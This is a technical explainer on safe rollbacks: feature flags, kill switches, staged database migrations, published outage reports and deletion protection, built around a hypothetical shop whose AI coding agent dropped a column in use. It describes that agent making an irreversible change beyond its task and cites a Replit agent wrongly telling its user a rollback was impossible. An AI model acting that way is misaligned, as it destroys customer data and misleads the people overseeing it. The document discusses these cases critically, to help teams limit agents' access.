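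Data left by the new version can also make a rollback cause a second failure. *Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026), a conference talk by an OpenAI engineer, describes a deployment in which errors climb while the old and new versions share a cache. The new version writes entries that the old version can't parse, so all the errors come from the old version. An operator who saw these errors would probably roll back, as would an agent or an automatic trigger. In Ostrow's example, rolling back increases the errors because more machines run the old version while the bad entries are still in the cache. Clearing those entries first, or completing the release, would avoid the extra errors.

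AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes preventing this by releasing a format change in two phases. For example, a team may want to change how its servers store data from XML to JSON. In the "prepare" phase, the team deploys a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. Once every server runs it, the "activate" phase makes the servers write JSON. If something then goes wrong, the team can return to the prepare version, which can read JSON. Returning to the original version would be unsafe because it reads only XML. An agent rolling back therefore needs to know which earlier version is safe to return to, as well as which one last looked healthy.

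Teams can find such problems before a release by rehearsing the rollback. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, whose engineers found that a rollback can leave a system in a different state from the one it was in before the deployment. They therefore test upgrades and downgrades before every deployment, roll the software back, and check that it still works.

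## Feature flags, kill switches and versioned configuration

Moving traffic back to an older version removes everything that came with the new one, including the parts that work. A feature flag lets a team reverse only part of a release. The flag is a named value that a running program reads to choose between two pieces of code in the same release, usually an old one and a new one. A team can deploy the new code on Monday with the flag off, turn the flag on for customers on Thursday, and turn it off an hour later without deploying anything.

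### How a program reads a flag

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, separates the check in the code from the component that supplies the answer. If the shop's agent had put its shorter payment timeout behind a flag, the check might look like this:

```
if flag_is_on("short-payment-timeout", default=False):
    timeout_seconds = 8
else:
    timeout_seconds = 30
```

Hodgson recommends that "off" always mean the existing behaviour and "on" the new one. An engineer then knows what turning a flag off will do during an outage.

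The speed of a rollback depends on where the program reads a configuration value. Changing an environment variable requires restarting the program, and changing a configuration file usually requires a new deployment. If the value is in a database or a dedicated flag service, the team can change it while the program runs. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes a flag service that writes each change to a central record and copies it across Cloudflare's network within seconds. The program reads the nearest copy.

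Cached flag values also delay changes. Flagship's browser version fetches values in advance and keeps them for a period the developer chooses. If that period is ten minutes, some customers could get the new behaviour for up to ten minutes after the team turns the flag off. An agent that turned off a flag and immediately tested the page might wrongly conclude that the flag made no difference.

The `default=False` in the example matters when the flag service is unreachable. OpenFeature, an open standard for reading flags that Flagship follows, has the program fall back on the default in its code. According to OpenFeature's *Providers*, this happens when no flag service is connected, and OpenFeature requires the same when the service has not started or has failed. If a flag has been on for six months but its default is still "off", a service failure sends servers that hold no copy of the value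 back to the old code. To avoid this unintended rollback, a team should change the default once the new code has become the normal code.

### Flags, kill switches and ordinary settings

Teams use flags for different purposes, and turning one off doesn't always bring back the previous version.

| | Release flag | Kill switch | Ordinary setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the shop | New discount calculation | Product recommendations | Payment timeout |
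| Usual value | Off until the release, then on | Feature enabled | A number or a piece of text |
| Going back | Turn it off, and the old calculation runs | Disable the feature, and customers do without it | Put back the earlier value, which somebody has to know |
| Normal lifetime | A week or two | Often years | As long as the application |

Hodgson describes an online retailer that could disable many non-critical features in its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale. Using a kill switch like this leaves the service reduced, whereas turning off a release flag restores behaviour that worked before. An ordinary setting such as a timeout has no "off" position, because setting it to zero or removing it would introduce new behaviour.

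### Versioned configuration

Ordinary settings need a version history rather than an on/off switch. With versioned configuration, every change creates a new numbered version of the whole set of values and leaves earlier versions unchanged. Before a new version takes effect, software validates it, for example by checking that a timeout is a whole number between 1 and 60. The system then releases the version as a canary and reactivates the previous one if errors rise.

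Many companies release code this way but send configuration everywhere at once. Cloudflare did so until two large outages in late 2025. In *Code Orange* (2026), Cloudflare announced that it had finished the repair work, which included a tool called Snapstone. According to Cloudflare, Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors network health and rolls back automatically. Teams can use it for a data file or a single flag. If a program receives configuration it can't read, it now continues with the last version that worked, where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale".

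Validation catches a configuration value in the wrong format but not a badly chosen one. A timeout of 8 seconds is a valid number, and only failing payments would show that it is too short.

### When a flag can reverse an agent's change

Turning a flag off restores the old behavior only if the old code still exists and works. If the agent had put the new checkout behind a flag and then dropped the database column that the old checkout reads, turning the flag off would send customers to code that fails. Old code can also break while the flag is on, because nobody runs it and other parts of the program change around it. Hodgson therefore advises testing a release with its new flags off as well as on.

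Turning off a feature flag is safe only if the new code has written nothing that the old code can't use. The same condition applies to rolling back a whole release. The old and new code share a database, and a customer may start a basket under one and pay under the other, so a new data format needs the same "prepare" and "activate" phases that AWS uses for releases.

Someone also has to be able to change the flag during a failure. The flag's control page shouldn't run on the system it controls, and a program that crashes before it reads its flags won't respond to them. Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed for the repair. It has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. When an agent makes a change, a person or a separate program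 should also be able to control the flag, since the agent may not detect that its change has failed.

The shop's payment timeout would meet all of these conditions. At 16:00 the engineer turns off "short-payment-timeout", and new payments get 30 seconds again, probably within a minute. Unlike in the Kubernetes example, the engineer doesn't have to search Git or rely on anyone's memory for the old value, because it is still in the code.

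Versioned configuration would work almost as well. If version 12 contains "30" and version 13 contains "8s", the engineer reactivates version 12. Both checkout images can read "30", so the order of the two rollbacks no longer matters. But Kubernetes still has to restart the shop's containers before they use the old value.

Neither method deals with the payments that the short timeout cut off. The shop stopped waiting after 8 seconds, but the payment company may have completed a charge at 12 seconds, so some customers could have paid without getting an order. If 3% of payments take between 8 and 30 seconds, this could affect up to 12 of every 400 attempts. Somebody has to compare the payment company's list with the shop's orders and refund or complete each one.

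People and conventional software, not AI agents, caused the three failures described next. They are useful because agents use the same flags and switches, and because each company or its regulator published the details.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

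Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work.

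When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer counted shares and so kept trading. In about 45 minutes, that server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The attempted rollback made this worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders still arrived with the flag set, so all seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The same flag value triggered different behavior in the old code than in the new, so an engineer or agent who reverts code needs to check which flags are on and what the older version does with them.

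Turning off the flag first might have kept later orders away from Power Peg, though the SEC doesn't discuss this, but it might not have stopped orders already in progress. Knight also lacked an effective kill switch. The SEC found no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

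### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, includes Google's full report on the outage, which affected Ventrata's checkout orders and payments. The outage began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within quota.

On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only with a certain kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the gradual release didn't test that part. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region.

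The code had no feature flag, but it had a switch, which Google calls a "red button", to turn off that check. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to roll out after about 25, and finished the rollout within 40. A switch that a team still has to prepare and distribute takes effect much more slowly than a flag that a running program reads every few seconds.

The red button removed the cause of the outage, but recovery took longer still because the restarting programs in large regions all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had to slow the restarts, and the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. According to Google's early account, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most other regions recovered in under two hours. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of impact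 on GitLab's own users.

Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, because it normally enables flagged code one region and one project at a time, starting with its own projects. A gradual rollout seems likely to have reduced the damage, but only if an early project had a policy with blank fields. Otherwise, Google could have enabled the flag everywhere without the faulty lines ever running. Google has since promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It has also promised to distribute policy data gradually, which deals more directly with what happened.

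It is still unclear how the button relates to ordinary flags. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a commentary on a reliability blog, notes that such buttons are usually built on top of flags, but that Google had the button without the flag in this incident.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The kill switch triggered this outage. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change increased the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect from 128 KB to 1 MB. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and engineers decided to turn it off because customers' traffic didn't depend on it.

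Cloudflare engineers followed the written procedure for the firewall rule kill switch, which the company had used several times before. But they had never applied it to a rule of the type "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as designed, but later code failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist. The bug had been in the code for many years.

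Staff applied the kill switch through a system that updates every server within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Customers on the older version of Cloudflare's software who used its standard firewall rules got an error for nearly every request. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. After automatic alerts, staff declared an incident at 08:50 and reverted the change at 09:11. Traffic was normal a minute later.

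The switch could undo its own damage in a minute, and the other 24 minutes were spent noticing the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as harmed by a system meant to improve reliability. Flipping a switch changes production, so each position needs testing on every kind of thing the switch can turn off.

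A global switch that acts within seconds is valuable when something is already failing everywhere. Before this outage, nothing was failing for customers, so Cloudflare could have turned off the tool on a few servers first. Snapstone now makes gradual release possible for such flags, and Cloudflare says its repairs would have prevented the outage. That is plausible, since errors on nearly every affected request are easy to detect.

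### Agents that write flagged code and change flags

In its announcement of Flagship, Cloudflare proposes that an agent write new code behind a flag, deploy it with the flag off, and enable it for itself or a small test group. If the measurements look good, the agent increases the share of users, and if something breaks, it turns the flag off. People set the limits but don't approve every step. Østhus (2026), the head of a competing flag company, welcomed the announcement in *Without feature flags, your AI software will break you*. Both companies sell flag services, and neither publishes figures on how often agents use flags this way or how often they turn off a bad change in time.

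Putting an AI agent's changes behind a feature flag is sound. Code behind a flag doesn't affect customers while the flag is off, and a person can turn the flag off later without understanding the agent's code. But this relies on the agent putting every change behind the flag. If it also edits a shared function that the old code uses, turning the flag off won't restore the old behavior, so a reviewer should read the changes outside the flag most carefully.

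Letting the agent control the flag is riskier, because the same agent writes the code, chooses the measurements and judges the result. The wrong discount that passed the canary's health checks would probably pass the agent's checks too, and the agent could release it to every customer within an hour. Its flag changes may also bypass the review that its code went through. Hodgson prefers to keep flag values in source control where possible, so they go through the same pipeline as code, but this is too slow for a kill switch.

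Turning a flag off can cause an outage, so letting agents turn flags off but not on isn't always safe. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), a configuration change in May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag that controlled how virtual machines report their condition. The checks meant to force a gradual rollout didn't trigger, and customers had trouble creating and deleting machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Engineers started the rollback 6 hours and 21 minutes after they got the alert, and it took 26 minutes.

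Much of this kind of delay comes from finding which change to reverse. Engineers usually check recent deployments, which don't include flag changes. Flagship records who changed each flag, when, and what the value was before. This helps only if each agent has its own account, because an agent's changes and a colleague's look the same in the log if they share one. Flagship can also return the reason for a value, and the reasons Cloudflare lists include "disabled" and a matching targeting rule. An agent could use this to confirm that its change took effect.

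Cloudflare explains in *Everything we launched during Agents Week* that it built a control called WriteGuard before letting agents change more of its internal systems, because it couldn't rely on every employee to configure every agent perfectly. For feature flags, a sensible limit would let an agent release its own feature to perhaps 5% of users. A separate program would turn the flag off if errors rose, and a person would have to approve any wider release.

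### The cost of old flags

Each flag leaves two versions of some behaviour to maintain. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Hodgson says teams needn't test them all, since most flags don't affect each other. He suggests testing the combination that will go live, the same combination with the new flags off, and often one with every flag on. *Feature Flag* recommends checking a flag only at the entry points to a new feature, which also makes the flag easier to remove.

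Agents can write features in minutes, so a team that requires a flag for each one will accumulate flags quickly. arc42's *feature toggles*, a page in a catalogue of software design approaches, recommends that whoever creates a flag also set a reminder or alert for when it becomes stale. Some of the teams Hodgson describes make a test fail, or stop the application from starting, once a flag passes its expiry date. Stopping the application seems a poor choice for production, since an overdue cleanup then causes an outage. Other teams limit the total number of flags, so that a developer has to remove one before adding another.

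Removing an old flag also removes a way to roll back, even though it seems like a good task for an agent. The agent should delete the check and the old code, deploy that version to every server, and confirm that no server still reads the flag before deleting it from the flag service. If it deletes the flag first, the remaining checks will probably fall back to their default and run the old code for every customer. The team should also never reuse a deleted flag's name, because a server that missed a deployment may still contain the code that the name used to activate.

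## Database schema changes: staged migrations, and when to fix forward

Turning off a flag, moving traffic back and undoing a Kubernetes rollout all restore old code, which then has to work with the current database. A blue-green deployment has two copies of the application but normally one database, so that all data is stored in one place. A schema migration changes the structure of that database, for example by adding or dropping a column, and affects the old and new versions of the application at once.

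If a migration drops a column, old application code that refers to it by name gets an error. Adding a column can also break old code if the database requires a value in the new column and the old code doesn't supply one. Dropping a column is worse because it also deletes the column's values, and rolling back the application doesn't restore them.

Suppose the column the shop's agent dropped was `delivery_note`, which held instructions such as "leave it with the neighbour". Image 41 of the checkout reads and writes this column, so if the shop went back to image 41 at 16:00, every order would fail, even with the payment timeout repaired.

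### Down migrations

Teams usually write schema changes as numbered files that a migration tool runs in order. Many tools let engineers pair each "up" migration with a "down" migration that reverses it. For the agent's change, the pair would be:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivery_note;

-- down
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN delivery_note text;
```

After the up and down migrations have both run, the table has its old structure, but every order's note is empty because the down file contains only the column's name and type. The sample down migration in GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide for the company's own developers, likewise adds back a dropped column of dates without the dates.

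A down migration can also hide data loss. If an engineer re-creates a dropped discount column with a default of zero, the old code runs without errors and charges everyone full price.

Reversing an added column means dropping it, so a down migration can delete data. Redgate's *Undo migrations*, part of the documentation for the migration tool Flyway, gives an example that creates a table of cars and adds a driving-licence number to the table of owners. The undo script drops both. Running it a week later would delete every car and licence number entered since. Redgate warns that undo scripts suit changes to structure better than changes to data. Undo scripts are also written for migrations that succeeded in full. On databases that can't apply a group of structural changes as all-or-nothing, a migration of ten statements may stop at the seventh, leaving a schema that the undo script doesn't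 match.

Prisma, which makes a database library, omits down migrations. According to Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, an engineer undoes a change by adding another migration to the history. This makes clear that the reversal is a new change, but the new migration can't recreate lost values any more than a down migration could.

In the PostgreSQL database, the notes may survive for a while after someone drops the column. *Dropping column from big table* (2024), a mailing-list discussion, quotes the manual's explanation that dropping a column only hides it, and that PostgreSQL reclaims the space as the application updates rows. *How to drop a column*, a guide on the Postgres.ai site, shows that an administrator with full rights can make the column visible again by editing PostgreSQL's internal list of columns.

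The guide presents this as a warning to people who drop a column to get rid of sensitive data. The method is unreliable for recovering data because it would restore notes only for orders that nobody had updated since the drop, and an order is updated whenever staff mark it as packed or shipped. Rebuilding the table permanently removes the old values, and managed cloud databases often don't grant the permissions needed to edit that list.

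### Columns that look unused

Engineers can easily mistake a column for unused and drop it. GitHub (2025) reported two outages in one month that began this way. On 5 August, its engineers dropped a column from a table used for pull requests. No code used the column directly, but GitHub's object-relational mapper, which translates between database rows and program objects, still included it in some queries. Errors peaked at about 4% of web and API traffic.

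GitHub deployed code that made the library ignore the column, and most services recovered within 40 minutes of the migration. The fix didn't reach some smaller environments, which caused a second, minor incident that evening. On 27 August the same thing happened to a table used by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and an average of 36% of Copilot requests failed. This time engineers repaired the schema. GitHub then temporarily blocked all migrations that drop a column.

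GitLab's guide explains that its library reads the list of columns when the application starts and keeps using that list, even for columns that no code mentions. An agent that searched the code for `delivery_note` and found nothing would therefore not have shown that the column was safe to drop. GitLab tells developers to make the application ignore the column in one release, drop it in the next, and remove the instruction to ignore it in a third. GitLab expanded its explanation of this rule after its own production incident.

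The agent could have tested whether any code still needed the column by renaming it instead of dropping it. Any such code would have failed in the same way, but one command would have restored the name with all the notes intact. *How to drop a column* similarly suggests taking away the application's permission to read the column, which also leaves the data in place.

### Expand and contract, step by step

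Redgate's alternative to undo scripts is to keep the database compatible with every version of the code in production, so that the team can roll back the code alone. Engineers do this with a pattern called expand and contract, which Hodgson (2023) describes as a widely accepted way to make a breaking change without stopping the service. The team expands the database to support both old and new code, moves the application over in small releases, and then contracts the database by removing what is no longer needed.

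Suppose the shop wants to split the `name` column of its customers table into `first_name` and `last_name`. Release 1 of the application reads and writes `name`. In outline, the SQL is:

```sql
-- 1. Add the new columns
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN first_name text,
  ADD COLUMN last_name text;

-- 2. Release 2 writes to both and still reads name
INSERT INTO customers (name, first_name, last_name)
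VALUES ('Ada Lovelace', 'Ada', 'Lovelace');

-- 3. Copy old rows, 10,000 at a time
UPDATE customers
SET first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
    last_name  = split_part(name, ' ', 2)
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000 AND first_name IS NULL;

-- 4. Release 3 reads the new columns and still writes to both
SELECT first_name, last_name FROM customers WHERE id = 42;

-- 5. Release 4 writes only the new columns
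ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN name DROP NOT NULL;
INSERT INTO customers (first_name, last_name)
VALUES ('Grace', 'Hopper');

-- 6. Drop the old column
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN name;
```

| Stage | Does the previous application version still run? | What a rollback loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add new columns | Yes, release 1 ignores them | Nothing, because they are empty |
| 2. Write to both | Yes, release 1 uses `name` | No names, but customers who sign up under release 1 are missing from the new columns |
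| 3. Copy old rows | Yes, release 1 uses `name` | No names, but if a customer changes their name under release 1, the copy is out of date |
| 4. Switch reads | Yes, release 2 reads `name`, which release 3 keeps current | Nothing |
| 5. Stop old writes | Yes, release 3 reads the new columns | Nothing under release 3; under release 2, names entered since this stage are missing or out of date |
| 6. Drop `name` | No, release 3 fails when it writes to `name` | Every value in `name`, unless somebody kept a copy |

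The copy in stage 3 should wait until every server runs release 2. Otherwise a server still on release 1 could change a name after the copy had passed that row, and the condition `first_name IS NULL` would skip the row on a second run. AWS verifies that a change has reached every server before starting the next phase, because a deployment tool may report success when only a minimum number of servers have it. AWS engineers have also seen changes pass every test and then fail in production. The tests missed the problem because the test environment had one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

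At stage 5 the old column starts to miss new data. To go from release 4 back to release 2, the team has to return to release 3 first, so that the application writes to both columns again, and then copy the newer names into `name`. Going straight to release 2 would show blank names for new customers. AWS leaves a gap between phases, usually a few days, to be fairly sure that it won't need to return to the version before last.

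Once stage 6 drops the `name` column, no release earlier than 4 can run, and the original names exist only in backups. This matters because the copy in stage 3 kept only the first two words of each name, so "Gabriel García Márquez" lost "Márquez" and Mary Ann Smith got the surname Ann. Before the drop, the team can find and correct these rows by checking where the two new columns, joined together, differ from `name`. An agent could count the mismatches in seconds, and a reviewer could reasonably require a count of zero before approving the drop.

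The shop's agent went straight to stage 6 for `delivery_note`. Nobody had copied the column's values elsewhere, and it was still used by image 41, which the engineer would want to restore two hours later. Removing the column in stages would have taken several releases over some days, and keeping it did the shop almost no harm. An agent spending twenty minutes on a slow checkout had no reason to start removing it.

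### Locks and load

Stages that delete nothing can also cause outages. *How to drop a column* explains that PostgreSQL briefly needs exclusive use of a table to drop a column, and adding one needs the same. If another query is using the table, the migration waits, and every later query waits behind it. The guide recommends that the migration stop waiting after 50 milliseconds and try again, up to 1,000 times.

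Copying rows puts load on the database for much longer. GitHub (2026) described a routine migration on a large, busy table that ran without trouble for several hours, then disrupted service as traffic rose towards the weekly peak. The disruption lasted about 66 minutes and affected pull requests most. For this reason, GitLab spreads large copies over time as background jobs. An agent that starts a copy when traffic is low needs a way to pause it when traffic rises, even if its session has ended.

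### Tools that automate the pattern

pgroll, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL, runs much of the expand-and-contract sequence itself. Farries (2023), in *How pgroll works under the hood*, explains that it keeps two versions of the schema active during a migration. pgroll builds each version from views, which are saved queries that an application can use like tables. The old application sees `name` and the new one sees the two new columns, while both work on the same stored rows.

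`pgroll start` makes the additions. `pgroll rollback` removes the new schema and leaves the old one unchanged, and it works until somebody runs `pgroll complete`. According to Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company, completing the migration removes the old schema version and the temporary columns and makes the change permanent.

pgroll therefore moves the point of no return to one command, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't decide when to run it. Neon advises waiting until the new application is stable and nothing uses the old schema, and somebody has to check that. An agent that ran `start` and `complete` one after the other would have used the right tool and gained almost no protection. Nor can the tool judge whether a rule for splitting names is right. The team writes the rule, and pgroll applies it to every row.

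### The case for rolling back

When a release goes wrong, the team can either roll back to the old version or fix forward by repairing the new one. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) says Google prefers to roll back, on the principle that "rollbacks are normal". The team that made the release rolls back as soon as it reasonably suspects a fault, and investigates afterwards. Hilton objects to fixing forward because people write the patch under pressure. At Google, such patches have often failed to fix the problem or made it worse. Even a patch that works moves the service further from a known good version, to one that has had less testing.

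Visser also points out that fixing forward is slow. Complex builds often take more than an hour, and a careful release to a thousand machines takes hours or days, so each failed patch takes up most of a working day. He once traced a fault to a few lines of Python, but the developers who understood them were nine time zones away and asleep, so he rolled the site back for the first time in its ten-year history. Colleagues were furious because everyone's work in that release had to wait another week, but rolling back became the default there.

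A team also needs to know less to roll back than to write a patch. It only has to believe that the release caused the trouble, and it can test that belief by rolling back. GitHub did this on 6 August 2026, during an outage that lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub reports that engineers rolled back the deployment that had triggered the outage and confirmed that its contents were not at fault. The rollback didn't end the outage, which happened because replacing running copies had briefly reduced capacity on a service already near its limit.

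### The case for fixing forward

McKinley argues in *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* that a web application cannot return to an earlier version, because its current state includes databases, caches and users' browsers as well as code, and a rollback changes only the code. In his example, a bad cache entry crashes the old version too, much as in Ostrow's shared cache example. The service recovers only when somebody writes new code that detects the bad value and fetches the right one from the database.

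McKinley also objects that developers who trust a rollback button take more risks, and that a single release may contain many people's changes, each of which somebody would have to check for reversibility during an emergency. He prefers to release small changes behind flags that are off, turn them on gradually, and reverse a bad change with a small new release. Hall's *Roll with the changes* similarly recommends shipping a Git revert as a new release, which Datadog calls a "rollforward".

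The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hilton accepts that a schema change can make a rollback unsafe, and recommends a "feature-free release" to avoid this. Like AWS's "prepare" version, this release only adds the ability to handle the coming change, and the features follow in a later release. This is the expand step of expand and contract, and it makes Google's practice of rolling back first possible. McKinley's argument is strongest when nobody has done this preparation.

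### What decides it

The choice between rolling back and fixing forward depends mostly on whether the structure of the data has changed. If the old code can't read what is now in the database, rolling back the code fails or does damage, so the team can either fix forward or restore the database. If the old code can read everything, the choice depends on how long each option takes, how sure the team is of the cause, and which new writes would be lost.

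Invented figures for the shop show how much one of these can outweigh another. Customers place 200 orders an hour, the same rate as between 14:00 and 16:00. From 16:00 the fault blocks 30% of them, or 60 an hour. Writing a patch takes 15 minutes, and building, testing and releasing it takes another 30. Each patch has a 70% chance of working, so the average repair takes 45 ÷ 0.7, or about 64 minutes.

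| Route | Time | Orders lost after 16:00 | Earlier orders discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the code, with the old column still in place | 5 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| Fix forward | 64 minutes on average | 64 | 0 |
| Roll back the code and restore the database to 14:00, with the shop closed | 60 minutes | 200 | 400 |

Rolling back the code is clearly best if the database allows it, but the agent ruled that out by dropping `delivery_note`. Restoring the whole database would lose 600 orders, though it looks like a more thorough rollback than fixing forward, and many of the customers behind the 400 discarded orders would already have paid. Fixing forward would do as much harm only if it took ten hours. The sensible repair is to add `delivery_note` back empty, so that image 41 can run, and fill in the old notes from a backup restored to a separate database. This combines a schema change, a code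 rollback and a partial restore, and it keeps all 400 orders.

### When an agent writes the patch

An agent can write a patch in a minute and is available at any hour, which weakens part of Visser's case, but it doesn't shorten the build or the release. Suppose the agent's patches take one minute to write but work only 40% of the time, because it is less sure of the cause. With the same 30-minute pipeline, its average repair takes 31 ÷ 0.4, or about 78 minutes, which is longer than the person's 64. With a five-minute pipeline, the agent averages 15 minutes and the person 29. On these figures, the agent is faster only when the pipeline takes less than about 18 minutes.

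The agent would also release 1.5 failed patches on average before one that worked, compared with 0.4 for the person, and each failed patch can write bad data. The 40% is a guess. The figures from Tran and colleagues can't replace it because they describe reviewed code, and people review little code during an outage.

Diagnosis is the weaker point. An agent that wrongly concluded that a rollback was impossible, as the Replit agent told its user, would fix forward when it could have rolled back. If the shop's agent blamed the new checkout code for the failed payments, it could spend an hour patching that code while the shortened timeout caused the failures.

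Written instructions can also mislead an agent. skills.sh's *Managing deployment rollbacks*, an instruction file for coding agents, covers the case where the schema is incompatible with the old code after a rollback. It instructs the agent to "apply a down migration or use expand-contract pattern", and never to release breaking schema changes together with code. Releasing them separately is good advice, but expand and contract can't help once the release has gone wrong, which leaves the down migration. If the release added a column, the down migration deletes any data customers have entered there since. Before dropping a column, an agent should at least count the rows that have values in it and save a copy of those rows.

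A team could let an agent carry out stages 1 to 4 and reserve the drop for a person. PostgreSQL permissions can't enforce this, because an account that can add columns to a table can also drop them. The pipeline that runs the migrations has to enforce the limit, as GitHub's did when it temporarily blocked dropping columns, and the agent must have no other way to reach the database.

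## Deletion protection flags and resource locks

PostgreSQL can't let an account add columns to a table without also letting it drop them, but cloud providers and Terraform can refuse to delete a whole resource until somebody removes a setting called deletion protection. Teams can set it in several places, from one line in a Terraform file to a policy for a whole company, and each covers different deletions. When an agent makes the changes, it matters most whether the agent can remove the protection itself.

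### Terraform's prevent_destroy

An engineer protects a resource in Terraform by adding a short block to its description:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # size, software version and so on
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy the database, including one that would replace it with an empty new one. `terraform destroy` also stops with an error. Both errors occur during planning, before Terraform has changed anything.

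Terraform doesn't copy the setting into the state file, so it exists only in the configuration. If an agent tidying the code deletes the database's block, the protection disappears and the next apply destroys the database. The protection is also missing when Terraform runs project B's configuration against project A's state file, because the setting is in project A's code. An engineer who wants Terraform to stop managing a resource without deleting it has to declare this explicitly. Scalr, a company that sells Terraform tooling, describes a "removed" block for this purpose, available since Terraform 1.7.

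### Settings at the cloud provider

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting does not stop an agent that sends a deletion request directly to AWS. Deletion protection set with the cloud provider applies whichever tool sends the request. AWS offers it for databases, load balancers, virtual machines and CloudFormation stacks, and calls it termination protection for virtual machines and stacks.

AWS turns on deletion protection by default for production databases created in the web console, but not for those created through the command line or API. Agents mostly use the command line or API, so the databases they create lack deletion protection unless someone enables it.

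A provider's deletion protection flag takes effect later than Terraform's prevent_destroy. Suppose the shop's agent runs "terraform destroy" by mistake and only the AWS flag protects the database. Terraform deletes dependent resources first, so it would typically remove the application before trying to delete the database it uses. AWS would block that deletion and the customers' data would survive, but the shop would already be offline. If prevent_destroy had also been set, Terraform would have rejected the whole plan before deleting anything.

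Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has locks that work on any resource. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two levels. A CanNotDelete lock prevents users from deleting a resource but lets them change it, while a ReadOnly lock prevents both. A lock on a resource group, a collection of resources, covers everything in the group, including resources added later. If any resource in a group has a delete lock, Azure blocks deletion of the whole group instead of deleting only the unlocked resources.

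Google Cloud's equivalent, a lien, is much narrower. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* explains that a lien can block only the deletion of a whole project, which is Google's container for a set of resources. An agent could still delete every database in the project. A lien also records a reason and the person or system that created it, which could help an agent or a new colleague understand why a deletion failed.

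Large companies can also set permission policies above the level of individual accounts. AWS calls these service control policies, and they limit what anyone in the covered accounts can do, including administrators. A company could use one to stop everyone except one recovery role from deleting databases or turning off their deletion protection. The policies don't apply to the company's central management account, which is a good reason to keep agents out of it.

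| Mechanism | Who enforces it | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevent_destroy | Terraform, when it makes a plan | Plans that destroy or replace the resource | Deletion by other tools, or by Terraform once the block is gone from the code |
| Deletion protection on a database | Cloud provider | Deletion of the database by any tool | Deletion of rows, tables or separate snapshots |
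| Termination protection on a virtual machine | AWS | Direct requests to delete the machine | Removal by automatic scaling, or changes to files on the disk |
| Termination protection on a stack | AWS | Deletion of the whole stack | An update that removes a resource from the template |
| Azure CanNotDelete lock | Azure | Deletion of the resource or its group | Changes to settings, or deletion of stored data |
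| Azure ReadOnly lock | Azure | Deletion and most changes to settings | Changes to stored data |
| Google Cloud lien | Google Cloud | Deletion of the project | Deletion of anything inside the project |
| Organisation-wide policy | Cloud provider, in every covered account | The actions that the policy lists | Other actions, and commands inside a database |

### Who can remove the protection

A deletion protection flag is a barrier to an agent only if the agent's own account can't clear it; otherwise it serves as a reminder.

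In Azure, a lock overrides a user's other permissions, so even the owner of a resource has to remove the lock before deleting the resource. Microsoft's training page *Use resource locks to protect resources* describes this as an additional step that guards against inadvertent actions. An agent with the Owner role can remove the lock itself, so the lock serves only as a reminder. An agent with the Contributor role, which allows managing resources but not access to them, can't remove the lock. Google Cloud has a separate role for changing liens, which a team can withhold from its agents.

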